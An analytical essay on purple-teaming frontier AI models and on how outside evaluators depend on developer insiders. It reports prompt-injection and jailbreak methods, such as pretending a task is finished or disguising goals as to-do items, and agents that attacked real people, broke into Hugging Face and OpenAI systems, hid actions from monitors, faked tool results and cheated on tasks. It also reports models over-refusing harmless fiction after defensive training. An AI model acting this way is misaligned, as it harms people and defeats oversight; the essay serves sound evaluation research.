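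OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5 per cent of requests on a set of jailbreak tests for cyber misuse, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributes the improvement to new training techniques. OpenAI also runs regression tests on jailbreaks that testers have already found, so earlier joint work may have helped, but the figures don't measure by how much. If the set consists largely of known jailbreaks, the results are also weak evidence about attacks that nobody has tried yet. OpenAI cites its internal and external testing as further evidence that Astra is more robust than its predecessor.

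Outside testers who receive powerful models with the protections off evidently need safeguards of their own. In August 2026, the UK institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that it could resume most of its work by 1 October.

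### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft launched the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in July 2026 to extend its internal AI red team. The company argues in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that no internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and specialist skills needed to test advanced models. Microsoft doesn't call the programme purple teaming.

The first part of EXTRA funds 18 university research groups on six continents. Their subjects include how attackers can manipulate AI systems and how AI can help people defend computer networks. Emily Tseng's lab at the University of Washington received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026), as did a New York University group that studies the long-term effects of very capable language models (NYU, 2026). If all 18 groups received the same amount, Microsoft spent $450,000.

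The gifts are unrestricted. This helps the groups stay independent, because Microsoft can't demand particular results in return. But the groups also don't have to test Microsoft's models at all, so the gifts are better understood as research funding than as a joint test.

The second part looks more promising for purple teaming. Microsoft is building a network of specialists, such as people who know a certain language or kind of attack, who can take part directly in red-teaming exercises. The announcement doesn't say which models they will test, whether they will see logs or versions without safeguards, or whether they will retest repairs. In it, Nicolas Papernot, a professor at the University of Toronto, says such partnerships give researchers access to frontier technology, but the announcement sets no terms for that access. It also reports no vulnerabilities or repairs, which is unsurprising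 because the programme had just begun.

### Would ordinary accounts have been enough?

None of these projects had a comparison group. A developer could create one by giving the same safeguards to two equally skilled teams for the same number of weeks. One team would have ordinary accounts, and the other would also have prototypes, logs and regular meetings with the defenders. The developer could then count the separate flaws each team found and check how many repairs survived new attacks. The auditing games made such comparisons for models, but not for a product's safeguards.

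Without such a comparison, the cases show that joint work found real flaws and that developers repaired at least some of them, but not that black-box testers would have missed the same flaws. Black-box testers probably could have found some of them, since CAISI broke the released version of ChatGPT agent and people sometimes find gaps in moderation by accident.

The attacks on OpenAI's monitors are more likely to have exposed flaws that an outsider would miss, because an ordinary user can't see a monitor's verdict or reasoning. OpenAI says that the UK institute's access and expertise exposed failures that malicious users would find much harder to discover. This supports deeper access, but it also makes those failures less urgent, since fewer attackers would have found them. Fixing them still seems worthwhile, because a company has many attackers, some of them have far more time than a government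 team, and details of its defences can leak.

Time and skill could also explain part of the results. The institutes' teams combined machine learning experts with specialists in security or biology, and they tested the same systems repeatedly over months. Anthropic thinks this continuity helped them find more complex flaws. It also values public bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a flaw, because they bring in many varied reports that a small expert team wouldn't produce. Anthropic bases both judgements on its experience and doesn't give a count of what each method found.

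The published cases may also be unusually successful, since the companies chose what to publish. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* looked for public responses to all outside findings, not only those from joint tests. It reviewed 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86 per cent, it found no public record that the company had made a specific and proportionate change and attributed it to the finding.

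Companies may have fixed many of those flaws privately, or announced a fix without crediting the people who found the flaw, and the Belfer Center's count would not include either. Even so, the public record rarely shows a developer naming its outside testers and describing what it changed, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

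## Does joining attack and defence make models safer?

Joint testing could make a model safer by helping the teams find more flaws, fix them sooner, or make the model resist attacks nobody has tried yet. A team can achieve one of these without the others. For example, it might find many flaws without fixing them, or fix them all and leave the model just as vulnerable to new attacks. Researchers have measured resistance to new attacks fairly often, though usually with programs as both attacker and defender. There seems to be no measured comparison of how quickly flaws get fixed.

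### More flaws found

The government projects had no comparison group, so the best figures on finding flaws come from automated attackers. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a model of the same name that OpenAI trained to attack other models, mainly through prompt injection. They tested it against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a 2025 contest for human red teamers. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and much better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them. GPT-Red, which had trained to work this way, did best.

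In another test, an attacker that saw the result of each attempt before writing the next succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts. The feedback included the target's full response, token probabilities and the verdicts of judge models, roughly what a helpful insider could supply. But an outsider with an ordinary account can also read a reply and try again, so the experiment is better evidence for revising attacks after each attempt than for cooperating with insiders. Wallace and colleagues also warn that humans may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never consider.

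Human red teams may find less when they work closely with the defenders. In *Organization Matters*, one researcher said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines. They become less creative and try attacks that the blue team has prepared for.

### Flaws fixed sooner

OpenAI repaired ChatGPT agent within one business day, which shows that joint work can be fast, but not that an ordinary report would have been slower. *Organization Matters* gives no repair times, but it describes what happened to red teams' findings inside organisations. The paper reports interviews with 17 people in China: five in-house red teamers, three engineers who doubled as red teamers, five university researchers, two contractors, a product manager and an outside expert on risk. More than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience.

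Several of them did both teams' jobs. One safety researcher planned and ran attacks, wrote up the results and suggested improvements to other departments. An engineer testing a fashion app attacked her assigned part of it, then worked out where and how to fix the problems. This should speed up repairs, because nobody has to explain the flaw to a colleague who has never seen it. The study attributes the overlap to tight resources and the need to keep adapting to new threats.

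The interviews suggest that the main obstacles were late testing and resistance from management. Red teaming usually began after the developers had built the software, and sometimes just before release, when a serious finding could mean an expensive redesign. On the fifth day of one test, a contractor's boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win. Another contractor's team got into a weather-prediction system and paused the sensors that fed it. The leadership was furious and ordered the team to stop attacking. The flaw was in the system's architecture, so the defenders couldn't fix it anyway.

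Other organisations tested only what regulators might check. One expert wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would produce any of four to five thousand restricted terms. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant firm on AI safety, since regulators would go after the worst. Red teams also tended to be smaller and more junior than the teams whose work they were testing. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers.

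The interviewers found their participants through social networks and referrals, so these accounts don't show how common such problems are. They do suggest that using outsiders isn't enough, because the two people who described pressure to go easy on the defenders were both contractors. Outsiders also need an agreement that the developer can't end a test because it is going badly.

### Why a patched prompt differs from a patched bug

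Fixing a software bug usually removes its cause. If a login page crashes on passwords longer than 100 characters, a length check blocks all of them, including ones nobody has tried. Another programmer can read the check and see why it works.

A developer usually can't repair a model by correcting a line of code, because no single line makes it comply with a harmful request framed as a role-play story. The developer instead trains the model on examples of the attack. This slightly changes a huge number of weights and makes the model more likely to refuse prompts it treats as similar. Nobody can list those prompts in advance, and the model may still comply with a reworded attack or refuse a harmless request for a short story.

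The repair can also be partial. An attack that used to work 40 per cent of the time might still work 1 per cent of the time, and a patient attacker can keep repeating it. Software patches can be incomplete too, but programmers can more often find out what they missed.

Training against one kind of attack can also weaken the model against another. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to refuse harmful requests that an attacking model had reworded. After this training, attacks that translated requests into languages such as Zulu worked slightly better on one of the two test sets. The average harm score rose from 0.040 to 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is still low.

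### Training on the attacks that worked

Automated purple teaming tries to get around this problem by using thousands of examples, which might teach the model more than one does. In the training loop for prompt injection, the developer pairs ordinary tasks, such as summarising an email, with things an attacker might want, such as forwarding private files. The developer rewards the attacking model for each successful injection, which makes similar attacks more likely. The developer then trains the target on the successful attacks, either by giving it correct actions to copy (supervised fine-tuning) or by letting it act and rewarding good results (reinforcement learning). Finally, the developer tests the target on attacks and tasks it hasn't seen.

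*PIPETTE* tested whether an attacker with a higher success rate produces a more robust target. It used two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 pairs of tasks. Against a small Qwen model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69 per cent of the pairs and RL-Hammer on 33 per cent. Against a small Llama model, PISmith succeeded on 27 per cent and RL-Hammer on 25 per cent. The researchers then trained each model on each attacker's successes.

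They tested the results on 40 pairs from AgentDojo, a separate benchmark for agents, using three new kinds of attack. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack did best, so lower is better. The last column is for PIPETTE's new attacker.

| Target and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
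| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith was the more successful attacker on both models, but training on its attacks produced the less robust target in three of four cases. With only 40 pairs, each pair is worth 2.5 points. Three of the four gaps between RL-Hammer and PISmith are just one or two pairs, and only the eight-pair gap in the top row is large. These results show that a more successful attacker doesn't always provide better training data, but not that it usually provides worse data.

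*PIPETTE* attributes the result to **mode collapse**, in which an attacking model finds a trick that works and keeps reusing it in different words. Both older attackers were rewarded for varying the text of their attacks, but RL-Hammer could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences. A target trained on thousands of such attacks may learn to resist only one trick.

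### How PIPETTE rewards new tricks

PIPETTE's attacker earns extra reward for succeeding in a new way. A language model describes how each successful injection misled the target, and the system turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $X$, it looks for a small set of basic strategies $D$ and weights $\Gamma$ that minimise

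$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - D\Gamma \rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert \Gamma \rVert_{1,1}$$

The first term is small when combinations of the basic strategies reproduce the descriptions well. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, penalizes using many strategies to explain one attack. In one strategy the system found, the attacker pretends that the user's task is finished and then issues new instructions. In another, the attacker disguises their goal as an item on a to-do list.

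A language model then grades how fully the known strategies explain each new attack, giving a score $E$ between 0 and 1. The bonus is $1 - E$ for a successful attack and zero for a failed one, so the attacker can't earn it by writing nonsense. The system regularly updates its set of strategies and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't earn the bonus again by returning to an earlier strategy.

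This seems to have worked. During training, the strategies in PIPETTE's attacks kept getting better at explaining a set of unseen attacks, while those in RL-Hammer's and PISmith's soon stopped improving. PIPETTE's attacks also produced the most robust target in all four rows of the table.

But PIPETTE's attacker had the highest success rate in training too, and it collected the most attacks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. This part of the comparison also fits the assumption that PIPETTE questions. The paper acknowledges that a lack of variety may not be the only reason the older attackers' data did worse.

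### PIPETTE's robustness and its cost in usefulness

Training an agent to resist injections can make it less useful. An agent can avoid attacks by stopping work whenever it sees a suspicious email, but then it doesn't help the user. When the researchers trained the Llama model on RL-Hammer's attacks by giving it correct actions to copy, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40 to 15 per cent.

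PIPETTE's defensive training tries to prevent this. The agent learns to check whether the material it has just read contains instructions, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also gets feedback on each token $y$ (a word or part of one) that it writes:

$$r(y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{P(y \mid \text{told to obey it})}$$

A positive value means the token fits an agent that ignores the attacker. A single pass-or-fail score for the whole task can't give this guidance, because an agent that gives up out of caution gets the same zero as one that obeys the attacker.

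The researchers then compared the full method with earlier defences on AgentDojo, using two automated searches that revise an attack up to about 250 times per task. The first, TAP, explores branching rewrites and drops the weak ones. The second, a genetic search, varies its candidates over many generations.

| Model | Defence | TAP success rate | Genetic search success rate | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
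|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

After the training, the two larger models completed only about one fewer task out of 97 in ordinary use. The drop was larger under attack. Before the training, Qwen3.6-27B finished 97.5 per cent of users' tasks during either search, though it often did the attacker's task as well. Afterwards it finished 87.5 per cent under TAP and 90 per cent under the genetic search.

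These results are impressive, but the attacks came from fairly weak opponents. The model writing the attacks had only 4 billion parameters and was given no description of how PIPETTE works. The process also had only one round of attack and training, so it couldn't find weaknesses that the training introduced.

Human purple teams can still borrow the idea of counting attack strategies as well as successful attacks, because a red team that reports 7,000 successes may have found only a few different flaws.

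### Fixing the shared attacks and missing the rest

The most serious objection to joint testing is that defenders learn to stop only the attacks they see. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) describes such a gap in GPT-4, which was vulnerable to attacks in languages with little online text because its safety training hadn't included those languages.

Markasserithodi and colleagues tested the objection by running the same defensive training twice with different attacks. One version of the model trained on attacks from PAIR, an established method that rewrites a prompt until it works. The other trained on attacks from a model that had to find jailbreaks without being given any examples. The researchers then attacked both versions with five methods and scored the answers for harm, giving zero for a refusal and higher scores for convincing, specific help.

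The version trained on PAIR resisted PAIR well but did much worse against methods that work differently. Its average harm score across the five attacks, including PAIR, fell by 28.6 per cent. The broader version's score fell by 43.2 per cent, although it was trained on none of the five. So both versions gained some general resistance, but training on one family of attacks left larger gaps. Apart from the translation attacks, the broader version had most trouble with PAIR, which adapts to refusals and against which its harm score fell by only 20 to 28 per cent.

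The better-defended model was also less useful. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation and reasoning, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. It answered all 100 ordinary requests in one test, but only 44 per cent of 250 harmless requests designed to look unsafe, and only 8 per cent of harmless questions about games and fiction. Many jailbreaks use fictional settings, and the model had apparently learned to associate fiction with attacks.

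Attacks can become more successful and more varied at the same time, but developers probably have to design the training for it. OpenAI's results conflict less with PIPETTE's than they first seem to. Wallace and colleagues found that training attackers alongside defenders made the defenders more robust than using fixed attackers did. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) also reports that its more successful attackers seemed to produce more varied attacks. But when OpenAI trained an attacker against only one defender, the attacker often used a narrow set of tricks. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied.

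### Held-out attacks and fresh testers

Developers can measure how much a model has merely learned the known attacks by testing it on attacks kept out of its training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. OpenAI also held back whole datasets and one field, software work by agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of the attacks in these tests. In another test, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 directly in scenarios like those of the human contest, and under 4 per cent of its attempts worked.

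But GPT-Red had supplied the attacks that GPT-5.6 trained on, so these tests may miss weaknesses that GPT-Red can't exploit. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that humans had written for the 2025 contest, but those people were attacking older models and had no chance to adapt to this one.

Revising attacks in response to the model can make a large difference. In PIPETTE's tests on AgentDojo, about 0.5 per cent of fixed attacks succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B with the SecOPD defence. When the genetic search used feedback from the model to revise its attacks, it succeeded on 30 per cent of tasks. A purple team that tests a repair only with a fixed list of attacks, even a secret one, could badly overestimate how well the repair works.

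The better test is to have skilled people who took no part in the earlier rounds adapt their attacks to the repaired model. If the original attacks now work 1 per cent of the time, down from 40, but the new testers succeed 30 per cent of the time, the defenders have mostly learned to stop the original attacks. If the new testers succeed only 2 per cent of the time with similar skill, time and access, the repair has probably made the model more robust in general. Once the defenders train on the new testers' attacks, the team needs other testers for the next round.

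## Can outsiders trust what an inside contact tells them?

New testers can judge a fix only if they know what they are testing. If they can't run the fixed model with its filters off, an employee has to do it and report the result. Even an honest employee can give them a false impression, and the testers may have reasons not to ask for more information.

### How a contact can mislead without lying

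The contact's report in the invented example with 200 prompts could have gone wrong in several ways without containing a false statement.

Suppose the contact only has time for 100 prompts and picks the ones that look most realistic. People tend to find an attack realistic when they have seen it before, and the defenders have probably prepared for those attacks. The contact is likely to leave out the odd prompts, such as requests for coded answers. In the example, those requests produced 3 of the 4 attacks that got through.

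The contact might also run the prompts on the newest version of the product, simply because that is the one they use. If the blue team has already changed the filter in that version, the result applies only to a version that no customer is using yet.

A summary can hide as much as a bad selection. If a contact sends only the filter's overall catch rate of 95 per cent and keeps the log, outsiders miss the most useful finding, which is that the filter catches a smaller share of coded answers.

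Slow answers do damage too, since a result that arrives two weeks after release can't delay the release.

The gaps outsiders find hardest to notice in a contact's account come from questions they didn't ask. For example, a filter might check typed text but not uploaded files. The contact knows this and answers every question, but the outsiders never ask about files because they assume the filter covers everything.

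An overworked engineer could do all of this in good faith. Contacts may also hold back because they fear losing their jobs. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other employees may well decide to answer only what outsiders ask.

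### What makes outsiders hold back

Outside testers usually sign a confidentiality agreement before they see anything private. A contract that Reuters obtained can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). Companies have obvious reasons to want this, but the information they call confidential can be what a reader needs to judge a risk.

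Developers often want to review the text as well. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators working inside the companies could publish. Both had publicly promised evaluators editorial independence the month before. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve full reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential details.

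Money creates a more obvious conflict. Anthropic will directly fund the work of its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, evaluators argue that they shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, takes no payment for its risk assessments. It does accept access and free use of models, according to its own *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

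Evaluators that refuse payment still want to be invited back. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may lose access to its next model, and few other companies have comparable models. This pressure is hard to measure because it influences evaluators even when no one makes a threat.

### The assurances METR asked for about GPT-5

In 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR evaluated whether the model posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR could gather some of the evidence itself. It had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of the model cheating on its tasks.

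Results like these depend on facts that only the developer knows. If a developer had trained a model to keep its reasoning looking innocent, for instance, finding nothing suspicious in that reasoning would be weak evidence that the model behaved well. METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that neither the measured abilities nor the monitoring results were misleading.

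The answers were testimony, and METR used them to decide how far to trust its own measurements. A false answer would not have changed the scores, but it could have made METR's conclusion from them wrong. METR later asked Anthropic for similar assurances and followed up with written questions and employee interviews. That seems a clear improvement, because a carefully worded answer is harder to maintain under further questioning.

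OpenAI reviewed METR's text on GPT-5 before publication. Sato, a METR staff member, listed the redactions on the forum LessWrong: further details and specific language from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public document that wasn't meant as formal oversight. But the missing language matters for this method, because readers need the exact wording to judge how precise OpenAI's answers were. For example, "we did not train the model to hide its reasoning" is a different assurance from "we are not aware of having done so".

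The arrangement had changed little a year later. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's full reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on the evaluation.

### What METR received for the Hugging Face investigation

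In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, investigate on its premises. Their investigation is the best public example of outsiders depending on insiders for evidence, because METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its terms in unusual detail.

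The two sides agreed on seven questions beforehand, one of them at OpenAI's request. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the quality of its own investigation and planned repairs.

METR has also said what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need, as The Decoder reported. It got some of this:

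| What METR says a thorough investigation needs | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
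| The ability to search training data | None reported; how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |

OpenAI said it had deactivated the internal model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so it had to request each dataset.

The way those datasets grew shows how much selection can matter. OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR raised questions in its first report about how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited the team back for two more days. In its second report, METR pointed out that the data was incomplete. On a third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found with a simpler search, for any agent that had used the main message board.

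Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the first set to mislead. But a search for signs of a break-in finds the agents that appear to have broken in and can miss others that helped them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said the team's view of the incident changed greatly over the six days, according to The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The team learned only on the last day how the agents had organised themselves. If OpenAI had not invited them back, METR would have had to publish a weaker account or none.

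METR also checked how complete the data was. It picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. It traced 93 to the exact action and another six to an agent in the set. Only one message was unaccounted for, so agents missing from the set probably wrote less than 5 per cent of the messages. Because many transcripts had gaps or ended early, METR estimated that the set held a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

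Both datasets came from OpenAI, so this doesn't rule out deliberate deception, but deception would have required removing the same agents from two large, differently organised records. An accidental omission from one record would probably have shown up.

METR had only OpenAI's word for other facts. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. OpenAI also attested that it had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and that METR was not missing any critical steps from the ten days before the wipe. METR saw one transcript from that period. OpenAI's copy of the message board held about 20 million entries. METR worked directly with the 1.2 million that began with the agents' usual marker, and examined the rest with an OpenAI researcher.

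METR also depended on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do most of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. OpenAI supplied the model free of charge, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. METR caught it making mistakes and taking the agents' explanations at face value. METR saw no case of the model lying, but couldn't rule that out.

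OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except for the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private version had more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. A statement at the top of the public version says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

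METR also disclosed in a footnote that it depends on good relationships with companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators after serious incidents. These concerns affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. Few evaluators admit this, but others probably feel the same pressure.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, objected mainly to the investigation's scope. He told reporters that it covered a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure was better evidence of how serious the incident was. Even a completely honest account of the chosen two weeks could not have answered that objection.

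### Ways to check the contact

Several methods could make a contact's answers easier to check. The table's last column draws only on published accounts of METR's and the government institutes' work, so a company may be using some of these methods privately.

| Remedy | What it can expose | In use or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test list lodged beforehand | Skipped or swapped tests | Questions agreed beforehand are in use; a lodged list of tests is only proposed |
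| Signed logs | Records that someone altered or deleted later | Only proposed |
| Model identifiers | A change of version between runs | Named versions are in use; proof that a name matches the model is only proposed |
| Hidden test items | Missing or altered results | Only proposed |
| Spot checks on the public interface | Claims that don't fit the released product | Open to anyone with an account; using them to check a contact is only proposed |
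| Second contact outside the product team | One employee's errors or omissions | Partly in use: METR questioned several researchers |
| Right to publish | Restrictions on the evidence or the report | In use, with widely varying limits |

To lodge a test list, the red team puts its prompts, settings and number of repeats in a file and computes the file's hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. The coordinator gets the hash before the test, and the contact gets the file on the day of the test. Anyone can later confirm that the list hasn't changed and see which results are missing. But the list doesn't prove that the contact ran the prompts on the right model, or ran them at all. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends more broadly that evaluators agree their rights to systems, information and staff before the review begins. A developer then can't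 easily restrict access when a finding looks awkward.

With signed logs, the system that runs the model digitally signs each record together with the hash of the previous one, so deleting an entry later breaks the chain. This protects only against changes by people who don't hold the signing key, so it works best if neither the contact nor the blue team controls the key. A signature also doesn't show that a record was true when it was made. METR estimated that agents had faked tool results in over 7 per cent of its transcripts, and a signing system would have signed those results along with everything else.

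A model identifier could be a hash of the weights combined with the settings of every filter. If two runs have the same identifier, the contact used the same system both times. It is harder to show that customers get the same system, because an identifier on the public product is just text the company chose to send. Identifiers can still at least prevent honest mix-ups. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding should apply only to the version and conditions tested, and that the record should list everything the evaluators had to leave out.

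Hidden test items are prompts whose results the outsiders already know, mixed in with the rest. Suppose they find 10 prompts that get a harmful answer from the public product almost every time. If the contact's report leaves out a share $q$ of the harmful answers at random, the chance that at least one of $k$ hidden items goes missing is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

With $q = 0.2$ and $k = 10$, the chance is about 89 per cent. The method fails if the contact recognises the items, which is easy if the outsiders found them with accounts that the developer is watching. A single missing item proves little, because the model might have refused that time. The outsiders should ask for several runs before they accuse anyone.

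Outsiders can spot-check what a contact reports by testing the public product themselves. If the contact reports the earlier figures of 40 per cent compliance and a 95 per cent catch rate, about 2 per cent of attempts on the public product should succeed, or about 12 in 600. If the outsiders make 600 fresh attempts and get 30 harmful answers, the contact used a different version or settings, or reported something wrongly. But a contact who falsely reported 10 per cent compliance and an 80 per cent catch rate would pass, because those figures also imply a 2 per cent success rate. The outsiders should use accounts the developer can't identify, though this may break its terms of use unless a safe harbour covers them.

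A second contact is useful if they report to someone else and answer separately. A security or legal employee has less reason than a product team member to protect the launch date, but still works for the same company. METR got some of this benefit by talking with nine researchers, since it could compare their accounts. It's less clear how freely employees can talk when a single company decides who may speak to outsiders.

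Outsiders can also ask for claims that a test could prove wrong. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around developers' safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes checking such claims against non-public information in its definition of an audit. A single unchecked action would disprove "Our monitor checks every action an agent takes," while "Our monitoring is strong" is hard to refute. The more specific claim also gives a contact less room to choose a flattering example.

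A right to publish lets readers know how much to discount the evidence, though it doesn't make the evidence any better. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, so its statement that nothing else important was missing carries some weight. METR and Redwood had weaker terms for a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system that summer. OpenAI got a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Readers of the summary therefore can't infer anything from the absence of a redaction notice. OpenAI also told the evaluators that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

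*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms from one of OpenAI's November 2026 evaluator agreements that restrict when Apollo Research can publish what staff tell it. Apollo needs either a formal attestation from OpenAI or independent proof, and it can disclose a refusal to attest. It can also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, as *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) announced. A formal attestation makes OpenAI answerable for a statement that an employee might otherwise have made in passing. But if OpenAI won't confirm a true and important remark and Apollo can't prove it, the remark may stay private, and readers would learn only that OpenAI refused.

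### Does close contact compromise independence?

Critics think these remedies leave the main problem in place. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret it. They worry that evaluators working on these terms will come to serve the developers' needs. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the paper's authors, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

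Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, rejects trade secrets as an excuse for limiting outside access. She told reporters that makers of nuclear and aircraft systems also care about their intellectual property, yet outsiders still get access to those systems. This is a fair point against refusing access altogether, but a weaker one against limits on publication, because an inspector can examine a design thoroughly without publishing it.

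Defenders of close contact reply that a distant evaluator may be independent and still miss the most serious problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model, and outsiders wouldn't know which questions to ask about those monitors.

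Apollo has an interest in this argument because it does such work, but some evidence supports the argument. METR and Redwood found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, which would have been very hard to do through a public chat window. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR needed the first dataset and conversations with staff before it could see what was missing and ask for more.

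Critics object to the developer controlling the access, while defenders want the access to be deep. These positions are partly compatible, because an evaluator could have deep access that the developer doesn't control. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests borrowing some rules from nuclear power, banking supervision and auditing, such as rotating evaluators between reviews or making them wait before taking a job with a developer they had assessed. Such rules would reduce the influence of a possible future job, but a developer could still refuse the next visit.

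Only legal requirements would do that, and American states have begun to write them. Kalkar and colleagues report that, starting in 2028, Illinois will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers' work on catastrophic risk. A California law passed in September 2026 lets the state officially designate evaluators but doesn't require any developer to use one. A federal bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments by licensed evaluators every six months.

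Compulsory access might make some insiders less forthcoming. OpenAI voluntarily gave METR extra transcripts and two further visits, and METR worried that harsh treatment would discourage such invitations. A company facing a legal inspector might hand over only what the law specifies, so the law would have to give inspectors the right to request more data after seeing the first batch.

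## When is direct access better than an inside contact?

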